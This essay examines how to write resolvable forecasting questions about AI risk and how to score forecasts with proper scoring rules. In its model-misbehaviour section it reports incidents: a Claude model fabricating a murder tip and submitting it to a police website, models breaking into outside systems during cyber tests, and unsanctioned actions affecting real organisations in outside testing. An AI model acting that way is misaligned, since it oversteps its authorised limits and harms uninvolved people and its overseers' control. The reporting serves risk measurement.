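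Another option is to drop the causal phrase. The institute also asked experts to forecast total cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031, and the median forecast was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone can settle that question without deciding which frauds were due to AI. But only one of the two conditions can come true, so the 52% difference between them, which is the part of the forecast that concerns AI, can't be scored.

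### The near miss of June 2026

The same survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and cited national security authorities without giving details. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, it had to switch off both models for all customers. It objected that the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The Center for AI Safety's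 *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 and that the model returned on 1 July.

The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order did not resolve its question, because it came after the models' release.

The ruling not to count the order was right, and the question was worded precisely enough to support it. Counting the order would have scored forecasters on a question they hadn't been asked. Vetting models before release is different from recalling them afterwards, and some forecasters had relied on this difference. Those who expected a late date argued that governments typically regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it.

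Still, a minister who read "50% by 2030" as the chance that a government would force a leading model offline would have been badly misled within days. The survey needed a second question, about orders to suspend a model already on the market. The forecasters' own argument about use and publication pointed to this gap, though it is easier to see in hindsight.

The case was also less clear-cut than it looks. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but Mythos 5 was restricted to selected partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). One could argue that Mythos 5 had never been publicly released and that the order blocked its release. Checking this would require the text of the order, which the government had not disclosed when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) was published. Most of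 the public evidence was Anthropic's own account, although a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

A harder test came two weeks later. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI complied and started with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). This time the government acted before the release, but it only made a request, and even a clairvoyant who knew all the facts would still have to decide whether a request can "restrict" anything. Ordinary usage doesn't settle this, since Axios described the arrangement as a request in its June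 headline and as "restrictions" in July, in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The reason given was "security concerns", so the judges would also have to decide whether security counts as safety. A poor result here would be the fault of the wording, and adding a line such as "including requests that the company publicly says it is following" would prevent it.

### How often settlement fails

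Even experienced question writers have to annul some questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical rate at about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write and check the questions.

Bosse and colleagues built a system in which AI agents write and screen forecasting questions. Agents drafted questions from news articles and company forecasts and added resolution criteria. Other agents then rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it, and the system kept only those with top marks. Of 14,073 draft questions, 1,499 remained after this filter and the removal of duplicates. All were due to resolve by the end of 2025, about three months after the agents wrote them.

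Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web separately to resolve the questions, and a fourth, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, broke ties. A human expert then checked 100 random questions, taking an average of 13 minutes on each. The expert annulled three, from which Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the system's questions need annulment. The expert also found four incorrect resolutions, which gives an estimated error rate of 4.9%.

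The AI-written questions may well be better than Metaculus's, but three annulments in 100 questions are too few to establish that. The 95% interval for the annulment rate is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. Questions that run for years also have more time to go wrong than those that run for weeks.

All three questions were annulled because the data needed to resolve them were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of figures, and in the other two cases the sources named in the question did not publish the necessary data. The Gemini agents on their own would not have annulled any questions. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

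The agents also had trouble using searchable databases and proving that something had *not* happened. A lack of news reports is good evidence that the US didn't attack Greenland, because everyone would hear of an attack, but it is weak evidence that officials didn't add five names to a sanctions list. Many AI incidents, especially those inside companies, could similarly happen without news coverage. None of the system's 12 topic groups was about AI, so its error rate on AI risk could be higher, though newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

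Small error rates in resolving questions do the most damage to forecasts of unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 1,000 events a 1% chance, and ten happen. If the system catches all ten but wrongly records 1% of the other 990 as having happened, the record shows about 20 events. The forecaster now appears to have underestimated the risk by half. The expert checked 100 questions and found one where an event was wrongly recorded as having happened.

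The accuracy of automated resolution also varies by subject. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that a system using a single language model correctly resolved 99.7% of sports questions, but only 84–85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency. Questions about AI policy look more like the politics and cryptocurrency questions than the sports ones.

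Disputes are rarer than annulments on Polymarket, where money is at stake. *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026) reports the company's claim that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote by holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, who decide appeals. When that article was published, more than 1,150 bets had led to disputes in 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Some voters had money on the contracts they were judging, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). A body that publishes risk forecasts should therefore not let the forecasters, or the companies they assess, settle the questions.

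AI models could serve as neutral judges instead. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found them reliable at settling disputed Polymarket questions but poor at predicting which questions people would dispute. Relying on a model to find every loophole before publishing a question would therefore be unwise.

### Easy to settle or worth asking

A question can pass every test so far and still be of no use to a minister. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock (2015), the psychologist whose team won the US intelligence forecasting tournament, describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers wanted to know whether the eurozone was stable, but forecasters could be scored on Spanish bond yields, which are only a weak indicator of that stability.

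A precisely worded question can still measure something other than what its writer wanted to know. *Best practices for question writing* discusses a tournament question about whether an incident in the South China Sea would cost lives. The concern behind it was conflict between states, but the question would also have resolved "yes" if a warship had accidentally run over a fishing boat and killed someone. Another example asks when an AI with no hard-coded knowledge will beat humans at Angry Birds. Few researchers were trying, so the forecast depended on whether anyone would take an interest and very little on how fast AI was improving.

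Extra exclusions prevent accidents of this kind, but they can also rule out events that matter. A 2026 version of the RAND question would not have counted the June order to Anthropic because it was not legislation, even though the order took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

Tetlock proposes asking a cluster of narrow questions around each broad one. A cluster on Chinese aggression would include questions about naval clashes, fishing rights and defence spending. People on each side of the debate say in advance how likely each outcome is if their view is correct, and the ratio of the two probabilities shows how much the answer should count as evidence for one view over the other.

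Suppose the claim is that AI-written code is making power grids fragile, and the forecasting question is whether an official report will attribute a large power failure to such code by the end of 2028. People who believe the claim put the probability at 40%, and people who don't put it at 10%. Someone who gives the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 80% if such a report appears (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1)) and lower it to 40% if none does (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9)). If the two groups' estimates were 12% and 10%, a report would justify raising it only to 55%, so the question would hardly be worth resolving.

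In Tetlock's class, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that several small acts of aggression need not add up to a large one, and Tetlock agreed. The small acts only make one side of a debate more plausible. The answers in a cluster may also share a cause, and five such answers carry much less information than five independent pieces of evidence.

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere recommends asking a few overlapping questions about fuzzy ideas such as human-level AI, for which a colleague knew of at least five definitions. But several questions take more work than one, and forecasters can find near-identical questions dull. Sempere also doubts that any number of questions would pin down an idea like "disempowering humanity".

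## Which AI risk claims can be resolved

Claims about AI risk can be sorted into six classes by the evidence that would settle them: measured capability, recorded losses and incidents, acts of governments and companies, model misbehaviour, counterfactual claims, and catastrophic or intangible harms. A published number is enough to settle some claims. Others need an experiment or a panel of judges, and a few would need decades of hindsight. One worry can produce claims in several classes. Fear of AI-assisted hacking, for example, raises questions about test scores, about money stolen, and about whether the thieves would have succeeded without AI.

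### Measured capability

One of the easiest AI questions to settle is "Will any publicly available model score at least 190 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 31 December 2027?" The research group Epoch AI builds the index by combining many tests into one scale. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November 2026, two days after the model's release. The question still needs a rule for what happens if Epoch AI recalculates the scale and old scores change.

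METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed another common measure, the time horizon. This is how long a human expert would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The AI Security Institute applied METR's method to cyber tasks and found that the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

Tests of this kind saturate. Once a model completes even the longest tasks more than half the time, testers know only that its horizon is longer than those tasks. A forecast of a 300-hour horizon then can't be scored until somebody writes longer tasks and finds experts to estimate how long they take.

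Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a software engineering test, by almost 40%. A question should therefore specify whether results from the best available scaffold count or only those from a standard one.

The main danger is that readers will mistake capability for harm. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the institute's open-ended biology questions, and the best models now do much better. But the harm depends on who uses the models, what laboratory they have and whether anybody stops them, which the test doesn't measure.

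### Recorded losses and incidents

Losses are closer to what governments worry about. A well-formed question is "Will the FBI report more than $30 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2027?" The FBI's annual total would resolve it, though that takes some months to appear. The Forecasting Research Institute was quoting the 2025 total by mid-2026. It was nearly $21 billion, about double the $10.3 billion recorded for 2022.

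Actual losses may not have doubled. The recorded total is the amount stolen multiplied by the share victims report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves took $100 billion in both years, and victims reported 10% of it in 2022 and 20% in 2025. The FBI's total would have doubled even though the amount stolen hadn't changed. A survey that asked a random sample of people about their losses, whether or not they had told the police, could show whether losses or reporting had risen. The FBI's total also includes frauds that had nothing to do with AI.

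Counts of software vulnerabilities depend even more on how hard people look. According to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026), the year's count passed 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. New counts appear almost daily, so forecasts can be resolved with negligible delay. But each flaw existed before somebody recorded it. A program with 100 known flaws may be safer than one with ten known and 90 unknown, since its maintainers can fix the flaws they know about.

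Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has barely changed. Because the number of recorded flaws doubled in a year, the same share means about 1,400 exploited flaws, up from roughly 700. The number of exploited flaws is a better quantity for a risk forecast than the number recorded, although it too depends on somebody noticing the attacks.

A rise in the number of entries in an incident database could mean more harm, more journalists covering the subject or more editors at the database. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1499*, a lawyer "reportedly" used an Anthropic product to draft a court motion and filed it with quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Another entry, from May 2025, also involves lawyers. It is based on three reports, and a machine assigned its risk category. Invented quotations in court are likely to be discovered because filings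 are usually public and the other side has good reason to check them, whereas someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice at home will rarely make the news.

Mandatory reporting should help because companies no longer choose whether to disclose incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of September 21, 2025* (2025). But a company can report only what it notices and considers critical, and outsiders can score a forecast only if the office publishes a count. That count may well rise in the first few years because companies are learning what to report.

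Forecasters can make these biases visible, though not remove them, by asking for a measure of effort, such as the number of people who filed a complaint, alongside each count.

### Acts of governments and companies

The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 suggests this question: "During 2027, will the US government, the British government or the European Commission issue a binding order that makes a company withdraw an AI model it has already released?" The evidence would be the order or a company statement that an official confirms. News of such an order usually comes out within days. The answer can mislead because these orders depend on politics as much as danger. A government can order a harmless model withdrawn out of panic, or leave a dangerous one alone because its maker is an important employer.

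Questions about whether a company has broken a safety commitment are harder to resolve, because companies often word their commitments loosely. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted security measures "that make it harder to steal model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude 4 You*. Almost any new precaution would make theft harder, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this commitment. An auditor or a whistleblower could, however, show that a company had ignored a rule requiring two employees to approve every copy of the weights.

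Companies can also change a commitment before they would have to break it. Time ran the headline "Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge" in 2026, and two judges could easily disagree about whether dropping a pledge counts as breaking it. A forecaster can avoid this disagreement by asking whether a company will delete or weaken a particular sentence in its safety framework, which anyone can check by comparing two versions. But this question doesn't cover cases where a company keeps the sentence and doesn't follow it.

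Declared danger thresholds can mislead readers for a similar reason. Anthropic released Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", stricter safeguards meant partly to keep the model from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It applied them as a precaution, before determining whether the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them. A question about whether Anthropic would apply Level 3 in 2025 would have resolved "yes", and many readers would have concluded that the company had found its model dangerous. Readers could also wrongly conclude that a model is safe, since a company that tests less thoroughly will have fewer crossed thresholds to declare. It is better to ask separately which safeguards the company applies and what it says its model can do.

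### Model misbehaviour

At about 11:30 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made up an eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder and submitted it to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the police did not know about it.

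Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). On 9 October, it published a report on this and other unintended actions.

A question about whether an AI model would send false information to the police between July and September 2026 would have been wrongly resolved as "no" if it had been settled on 1 October.

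Other incidents took longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cyber tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. In August the company noticed that it had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. A forecaster who used the July count of three as a base rate would therefore have started a quarter too low. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe, which makes a large number of undiscovered break-ins at the company less likely.

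The timing of discoveries can depend on what other companies do. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that it began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The number a forecaster would most want is how often in the past year Anthropic's internally deployed models acted outside their authorised containers, the closed environments they were supposed to stay in. Casar complained that Anthropic had not answered that question.

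A question about misbehaviour should therefore leave time for late discoveries: "Will Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI publish, by 31 December 2028, an account of one of its models submitting false information to a government website during 2027?" The evidence comes from the companies' own reports, which can appear more than six months after an incident. Because only published incidents count, a company that reads millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds looks worse than one that never checks or doesn't publish what it finds.

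Voluntary reports also tend to lack details that a scorer needs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four categories, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, but does not name the affected organisations. Anthropic says it withheld the names to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because they had asked for anonymity. Those reasons are defensible, but without names, an outsider tallying cases from several sources may count the same one twice.

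Outside testers can measure how often a model takes unsanctioned actions. In the AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, such actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 95% interval is roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. Anthropic's first search had found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, a rate some 10,000 times lower.

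The two rates differ so much because the institute deliberately gave the model internet access and counted a broader set of actions, whereas Anthropic searched runs in which a model might have had access by mistake. In both cases the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release, so neither figure gives the chance that Claude will misbehave for an ordinary customer. But if an outside body repeated the same test on each new model and published every result, forecasters would have a series that doesn't depend on a company's willingness to disclose its models' misbehavior.

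### Counterfactual claims

How much AI helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. An experiment can estimate the effect by comparing a group that uses AI with a similar group that doesn't. The AI Security Institute had people without a scientific background write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

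Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25, and 4.7 times that is 1.175, or a 54% success rate with AI. If only 2% had succeeded, the same ratio would raise success to about 9%. The gain would be 34 percentage points in the first case and about seven in the second, so a forecast question should be about the difference in percentage points.

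One suitable question would be, "In the first randomized trial of this kind that the institute publishes in 2027, will the success rate be at least 20 percentage points higher with AI?" If the institute publishes no such trial, the question is annulled. The evidence takes months to collect and write up, and newer models may have replaced the ones in the trial by then. The comparison group is also becoming harder to define. Search engines now answer many queries with AI, so "the internet alone" could mean something different in 2027 than it did in 2025.

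The result covers only one step of an attack, so it misleads readers who apply it to the whole attack. Someone with a feasible protocol still has to produce the virus, and volunteers in a study may differ from terrorists in patience, money and skill. No ethical experiment can cover the remaining steps. After a real attack, the only way to estimate AI's contribution would be to ask experts what the attackers could have done without it, and the experts could reasonably disagree.

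### Catastrophic and intangible harms

Some catastrophes are easy to define. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Population figures would show how many people died, perhaps a year or two later, and a panel would have to decide on AI's role. The median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The main problem is that the likely answer in 2030, "no", could mislead readers, since it would be unsurprising under either forecast.

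Most statements about AI catastrophe are much less precise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a recent attempt to put numbers on them. The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own.

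For each risk in their area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In a "business as usual" scenario, they gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of more than 10% of causing catastrophic harm. The average was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

The difficulty is defining "catastrophic". The public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives as examples more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or "the collapse of democratic norms or privacy". The full scale covers ten areas of harm, and its catastrophic level includes "authoritarian lock-in", a "total surveillance state" and an "inability to discern facts".

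Imagine a judge who has to settle the forecasts in late 2030. AI-assisted fraud has cost $50 billion, and one large country has become a dictatorship with the help of AI surveillance. The judge would run into several problems:

- **The fraud has no level.** Severe financial loss ends at $10 billion and catastrophic loss begins at $100 billion. The FBI's entire total for 2025 would fall into the same gap.
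- **The dictatorship's level depends on the future.** An "authoritarian takeover" is severe, while "lock-in" is catastrophic. To tell them apart in 2030, the judge would have to know whether the regime will last.
- **The labels and the numbers conflict.** The catastrophic level for financial loss reads "economic collapse", but it starts at $100 billion, about a tenth of one percent of the world's annual output.
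- **The risks overlap.** Saeri and colleagues note that an AI that helps make a bioweapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Two other items, competitive dynamics and governance failure, are causes of harm more than kinds of harm.
- **Nobody can tell which scenario came true.** Business as usual assumes no additional measures against AI risk. A second scenario assumes "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and different experts may have imagined different policies. New AI laws have taken effect since the survey, so the judge might have to annul the first set of forecasts and would not know whether the second applied.

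Saeri and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They describe the numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across 10%. Sampling error could too. For example, the average for false information was 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

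Averages also hide disagreement. If 90 experts say 2% and 10 say 90%, the average is 10.8%, which is not close to anyone's estimate. A reader also can't combine the 18 risks into one probability, because many of them share causes and the experts never estimated the joint probability. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

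The study can still be useful, since a ranking can help a government decide what to investigate first. Any scale that covers both deaths and harm to democracy will involve awkward comparisons. But it is misleading to quote "a 10% chance of catastrophe" as though it were a forecast that events could confirm.

### Rewriting one item

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers malware, autonomous weapons, bioweapons and more, so a usable version has to begin by choosing one of them:

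"Will a single cyberattack that begins between 1 January 2027 and 30 September 2030 cause at least $100 billion in direct financial losses, in 2026 dollars, with AI as a substantial contributing factor?"

The loss figure would be the median of all estimates that governments, central banks and insurers publish by 30 September 2031. Three investigators, appointed before the question opens, would decide by majority whether AI wrote the malware or ran a substantial part of the attack. They would annul the question if there were fewer than three loss estimates.

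The experts' 21.0% estimate covered every kind of weapon and ten areas of harm, so the probability of this one event should be far lower. Versions with thresholds of $1 billion and $10 billion would be worth adding because they are more likely to produce a "yes" that forecasters can learn from.

Harm to democracy needs its own question. The Forecasting Research Institute used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that the number of authoritarian countries among the ten would reach four or more by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The index can be used to check whether that happens, but not whether AI caused the change or whether the change is permanent.

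### What an index would leave out

Most of the six classes contain some claims that a published record can settle, some that need a panel's judgement, and some that nobody can settle in time to be useful.

| Class | Resolvable now | Resolvable by a panel | Not resolvable in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | A model's score on a named test | Whether the score shows a dangerous ability | What a model could do with methods nobody has tried |
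| Losses and incidents | The FBI's annual total | The share of losses due to AI | Losses that nobody notices |
| Acts of governments and companies | A binding order to withdraw a model | Whether a company broke a loosely worded commitment | Whether the act prevented a disaster |
| Model misbehaviour | The rate in a repeated outside test | How serious an incident was | Misbehaviour that leaves no trace |
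| Counterfactual claims | The result of a controlled trial | Whether an attack needed AI | How many attacks safeguards deterred |
| Catastrophic and intangible harms | Whether total deaths passed a threshold | Democratic decline on an index that experts score | Authoritarian lock-in, permanent loss of control |

The last column contains much of what worries people most about advanced AI, including a permanent loss of human control, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, and the slow transfer of decisions from people to machines. Human extinction also belongs there, because nobody would be left to resolve the question.

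If a government combined the first column into a single index, for example by averaging the yearly growth in test scores, FBI-reported losses, recorded vulnerabilities and disclosed incidents, the result would depend partly on how much people look for problems and disclose them. The index would have risen steeply in 2026, partly because researchers found more flaws and Anthropic read more of its transcripts. If companies stopped publishing incidents in 2027, it would fall even if their models behaved worse.

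The index's omissions matter more than its noise. Suppose the index measures 30% of the expected harm from AI (an invented figure). A campaign against fraud and hacking that halved the measured harm would halve the index but cut total expected harm by only 15%. A minister who saw the index fall by half might reasonably move money away from AI safety, even though 85% of the expected harm remained.

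## Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number once the question has resolved. If forecasters can expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe, some will, and readers will get the wrong probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score than the one they expect from reporting what they actually believe. It is strictly proper if they expect a worse score from any other report.

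### The Brier score and a rule that fails

The Brier score is strictly proper. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, prove this in two lines. Let q be the true chance of the event and p the reported probability. The score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero, its minimum, when p = q. The same algebra holds if q is the forecaster's belief. Someone who believes the probability is 20% expects a score of 0.16 if they report 20%, 0.20 if they report 0%, and 0.25 if they report 50%.

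Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome without squaring, can reward dishonest reports. The forecaster who believes 20% and reports p expects a score of 0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p, or 0.2 + 0.6p. Lower scores are better, so the best report is 0%, with an expected score of 0.20, compared with 0.32 for honestly reporting 20%. Anyone who thought an event less likely than not would do best to report 0%, so if a government scored its AI risk forecasts this way, every risk below 50% could be reported as 0%.

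Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the same rule in another form, in which the score is the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome, and higher is better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly answers 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who answers 5% scores 0.80.

### The log score

The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but the two scores treat confident misses very differently.

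| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

When an event happens, the Brier score of a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance is barely worse than that of one who said 1%. Under the log score, each tenfold reduction in the forecast probability adds 2.3 to the penalty, without limit. A single forecast of 0% for something that happens makes a forecaster's average infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts were. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which also prevents forecasters from reporting a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe.

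The Brier and log scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose two people forecast 20 possible accidents, one of which happens. One gives each accident a 10% chance and the other gives each 0.1%. Lower scores are better on both rules. The 0.1% forecaster is barely ahead on average Brier score, at 0.0499 to 0.0500, but the 10% forecaster is well ahead on average log score, at 0.22 to 0.35. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) explains that every strictly proper rule favours the true probabilities in the long run, but that with limited data the choice of rule can change the ranking. A forecasting programme should therefore choose its rule before the questions open, so that nobody can later pick the one that favours a particular forecaster.

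### Why there are many proper rules

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules, which can be seen by plotting the expected score against the true chance q. For a fixed report, the plot is a straight line, because the expected score is an average of two fixed numbers weighted by q and 1 − q. For a report of 20%, the Brier line rises from 0.04 at q = 0 to 0.64 at q = 1. For a report of 50%, it is flat at 0.25.

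The lines for all possible reports lie on or above an arch with height q(1 − q), and each line touches the arch only where the report equals the true chance. An honest forecaster's expected score is therefore on the arch, and any other report would raise it, which is worse.

The tangent lines of any other arch that curves all the way along also define a strictly proper rule. Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every strictly proper rule comes from such an arch. Mathematicians usually treat scores as rewards, which turns the arch upside down into a bowl, or convex function. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general version of this result in 1956 for questions with a finite number of outcomes. Leonard Savage developed the theory in 1971. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version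 2007) extended it to almost any kind of forecast.

The shape of the arch determines which decisions count most. Suppose many officials will each act if the probability of an attack exceeds their own threshold. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)). Under the log score, an official who would act at 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much as one who would act at 50%. Governments often prepare for disasters they consider unlikely, which is a good argument for using the log score in forecasts of AI risk. Metaculus chose it for a similar reason, to be more sensitive to events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

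### Scoring a forecast of cybercrime losses

Many of the best questions about AI risk have a quantity as their answer. Suppose a forecaster predicts the FBI's total for losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2027, with a median of $30 billion and a 90% range from $22 billion to $50 billion (invented numbers). These three figures are quantiles, values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below: 5% for $22 billion, 50% for $30 billion and 95% for $50 billion.

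Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores each of them separately. If the outcome is above the quantile, the loss is the distance times the stated chance. If it is below, the loss is the distance times one minus that chance. For a recorded total of $40 billion, the losses, in billions of dollars, are:

- 5% quantile: 0.05 × 18 = 0.9
- median: 0.5 × 10 = 5.0
- 95% quantile: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

The total is 6.4. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the range they believe. Raising the top of the range by $1 billion reduces the penalty by about 0.95 if the outcome is above the range and adds 0.05 if it isn't. The forecaster should therefore keep raising the top until they think the chance of a higher outcome is 5%.

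For the median, quantile loss is half the absolute error, so absolute error works well here even though it fails for yes/no events. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that absolute error is the right way to elicit a median. An event with a 20% chance, counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, has a median of 0, which is why the forecaster in the earlier example did best by reporting 0%.

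The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole distribution by adding up the Brier scores for the question "Will losses be at most $X billion?" over all values of X. Three quantiles don't specify a whole distribution, so we assume that the probability is spread evenly between them and that the outer 5% on each side extends to $18 billion and $70 billion. The forecast then gives a 61% chance that losses are at most $35 billion. Losses turn out to be $40 billion, so the Brier score at the $35 billion threshold is 0.38. At $45 billion, the forecast gives 84% and the score is 0.03. Adding up the scores over all thresholds gives a CRPS of $4.9 billion.

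The score is in dollars, like the data, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. A forecast of exactly $30 billion would have scored $10 billion.

The table compares this forecast with an overconfident one that has the same median but a 90% range of only $28 billion to $32 billion. The outer 5% on each side of the narrow forecast extends $1 billion beyond that range. Scores are in billions of dollars.

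| Recorded losses | Quantile loss, wide range | Quantile loss, narrow range | CRPS, wide range | CRPS, narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $31 billion | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| $40 billion | 6.4 | 13.2 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| $60 billion | 26.4 | 43.2 | 20.9 | 29.2 |

The narrow forecast scores better than the wide one if losses are close to $30 billion and much worse otherwise. A forecaster who believes the wide range is right can't expect to improve their score by narrowing it.

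Some reasonable-looking rules for scoring forecasts of quantities are not proper. One example, from Gneiting and Raftery, scores a distribution by its average squared distance from the outcome. A forecaster would do best under this rule by putting all the probability on one number, the mean, so readers would not see the range of outcomes the forecaster thought likely.

The log score also works for quantities, using the height of the forecast's probability curve at the outcome, but it gives no credit for near misses. A forecaster who put most of the probability at $39 billion and almost none at $40 billion would score very badly if losses were $40 billion. The CRPS is probably better for losses, where a nearly correct forecast is still useful.

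### Forecasts that change over time

A standing programme lets forecasters revise their probabilities as news arrives. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that averaging their daily scores over the days a question was open is an improper scoring rule if the question can close early.

Consider a question that asks whether a government will order a company to withdraw an AI model within the next 52 weeks. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of an order at the end of the second week and no chance after that. If the order comes, the question closes and the first two weeks make up the forecaster's entire score. If it doesn't, the question runs all year, and the first two weeks make up only 2/52 of the score. The expected score for reporting p in those weeks, and 0% afterwards, is

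0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

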